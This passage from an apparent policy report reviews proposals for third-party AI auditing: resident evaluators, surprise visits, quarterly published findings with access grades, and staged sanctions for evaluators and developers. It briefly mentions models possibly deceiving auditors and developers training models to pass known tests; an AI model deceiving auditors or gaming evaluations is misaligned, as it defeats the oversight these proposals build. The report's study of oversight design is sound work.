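Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay inside AI companies continuously, as federal inspectors do at American nuclear plants and the largest banks. Evaluators could check whether earlier problems had been fixed, and they would see each new model as it arrived, which would solve much of the problem of models changing between audits. But factory auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited before, so permanent evaluators might grow lenient. The paper suggests that colleagues outside the company review the evaluators' findings, and that evaluators rotate if there are enough of them.

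Where evaluators can't be on site permanently, unannounced visits could make it harder for a company to prepare. The PIP case supports this, though the hospital record suggests the benefit may be limited. The paper also notes that a company may need notice to vet visitors and arrange secure computers. Surprise visits would be much easier to organise if the company had already given evaluators passes and laptops.

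### Published findings

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months, and developers to publish what they will do in response. Developers could remove sensitive information from the reports, but not findings they simply disliked. Brundage and colleagues would add a grade for how much the auditors could see. Its four levels range from audits that rely heavily on information from the company to audits that could rule out serious deception, which aren't yet feasible. The grade would show readers whether a clean report was based on a few interviews or on months of access.

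The Belfer Center's figures are the best evidence on whether publication is enough, and they are discouraging. All 449 evaluation reports were public, but most serious findings had no documented response. Publication worked better for browser makers, who had the power to act on the public evidence. Requiring companies to respond by a deadline would at least show which findings they had ignored.

Publication also has drawbacks. Details of a test can help developers train models to pass it, and staff may be less candid if they expect a report to quote them. Brundage and colleagues therefore accept that auditors should keep some methods private and that companies should agree not to train models on the test questions.

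### Staged sanctions

Kalkar and colleagues describe a staged system for evaluators. An evaluator would get a deadline to correct a minor problem in its work. If its conclusions lacked support, it would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments and could lose its licence. PCI assessors on probation, by contrast, could keep assessing clients.

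The proposals are vaguer about what should happen to developers that fail. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as evidence and leave the consequences to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. Charnock and colleagues would send unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if other measures fail. The older schemes suggest setting dates for sanctions. Symantec's customers knew when each group of certificates would stop working, while the Texas Department of Agriculture could go on certifying farms for years after its first bad audit. A regulator could, for example, announce that a developer may not release its next model until an evaluator has confirmed that a particular problem is fixed. Each week of delay would lose the developer money without harming existing customers.

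That requires a regulator with the legal power to stop a release, which the White House accord doesn't create. Kalkar and colleagues admit that most of the other bodies in these plans don't exist yet either, including the fund, its administrator and the institutions that would certify evaluators.

Companies may also exploit an incomplete system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. In South Korea, for example, a company with an ISMS-P certificate could get part of its fine halved after a data breach.
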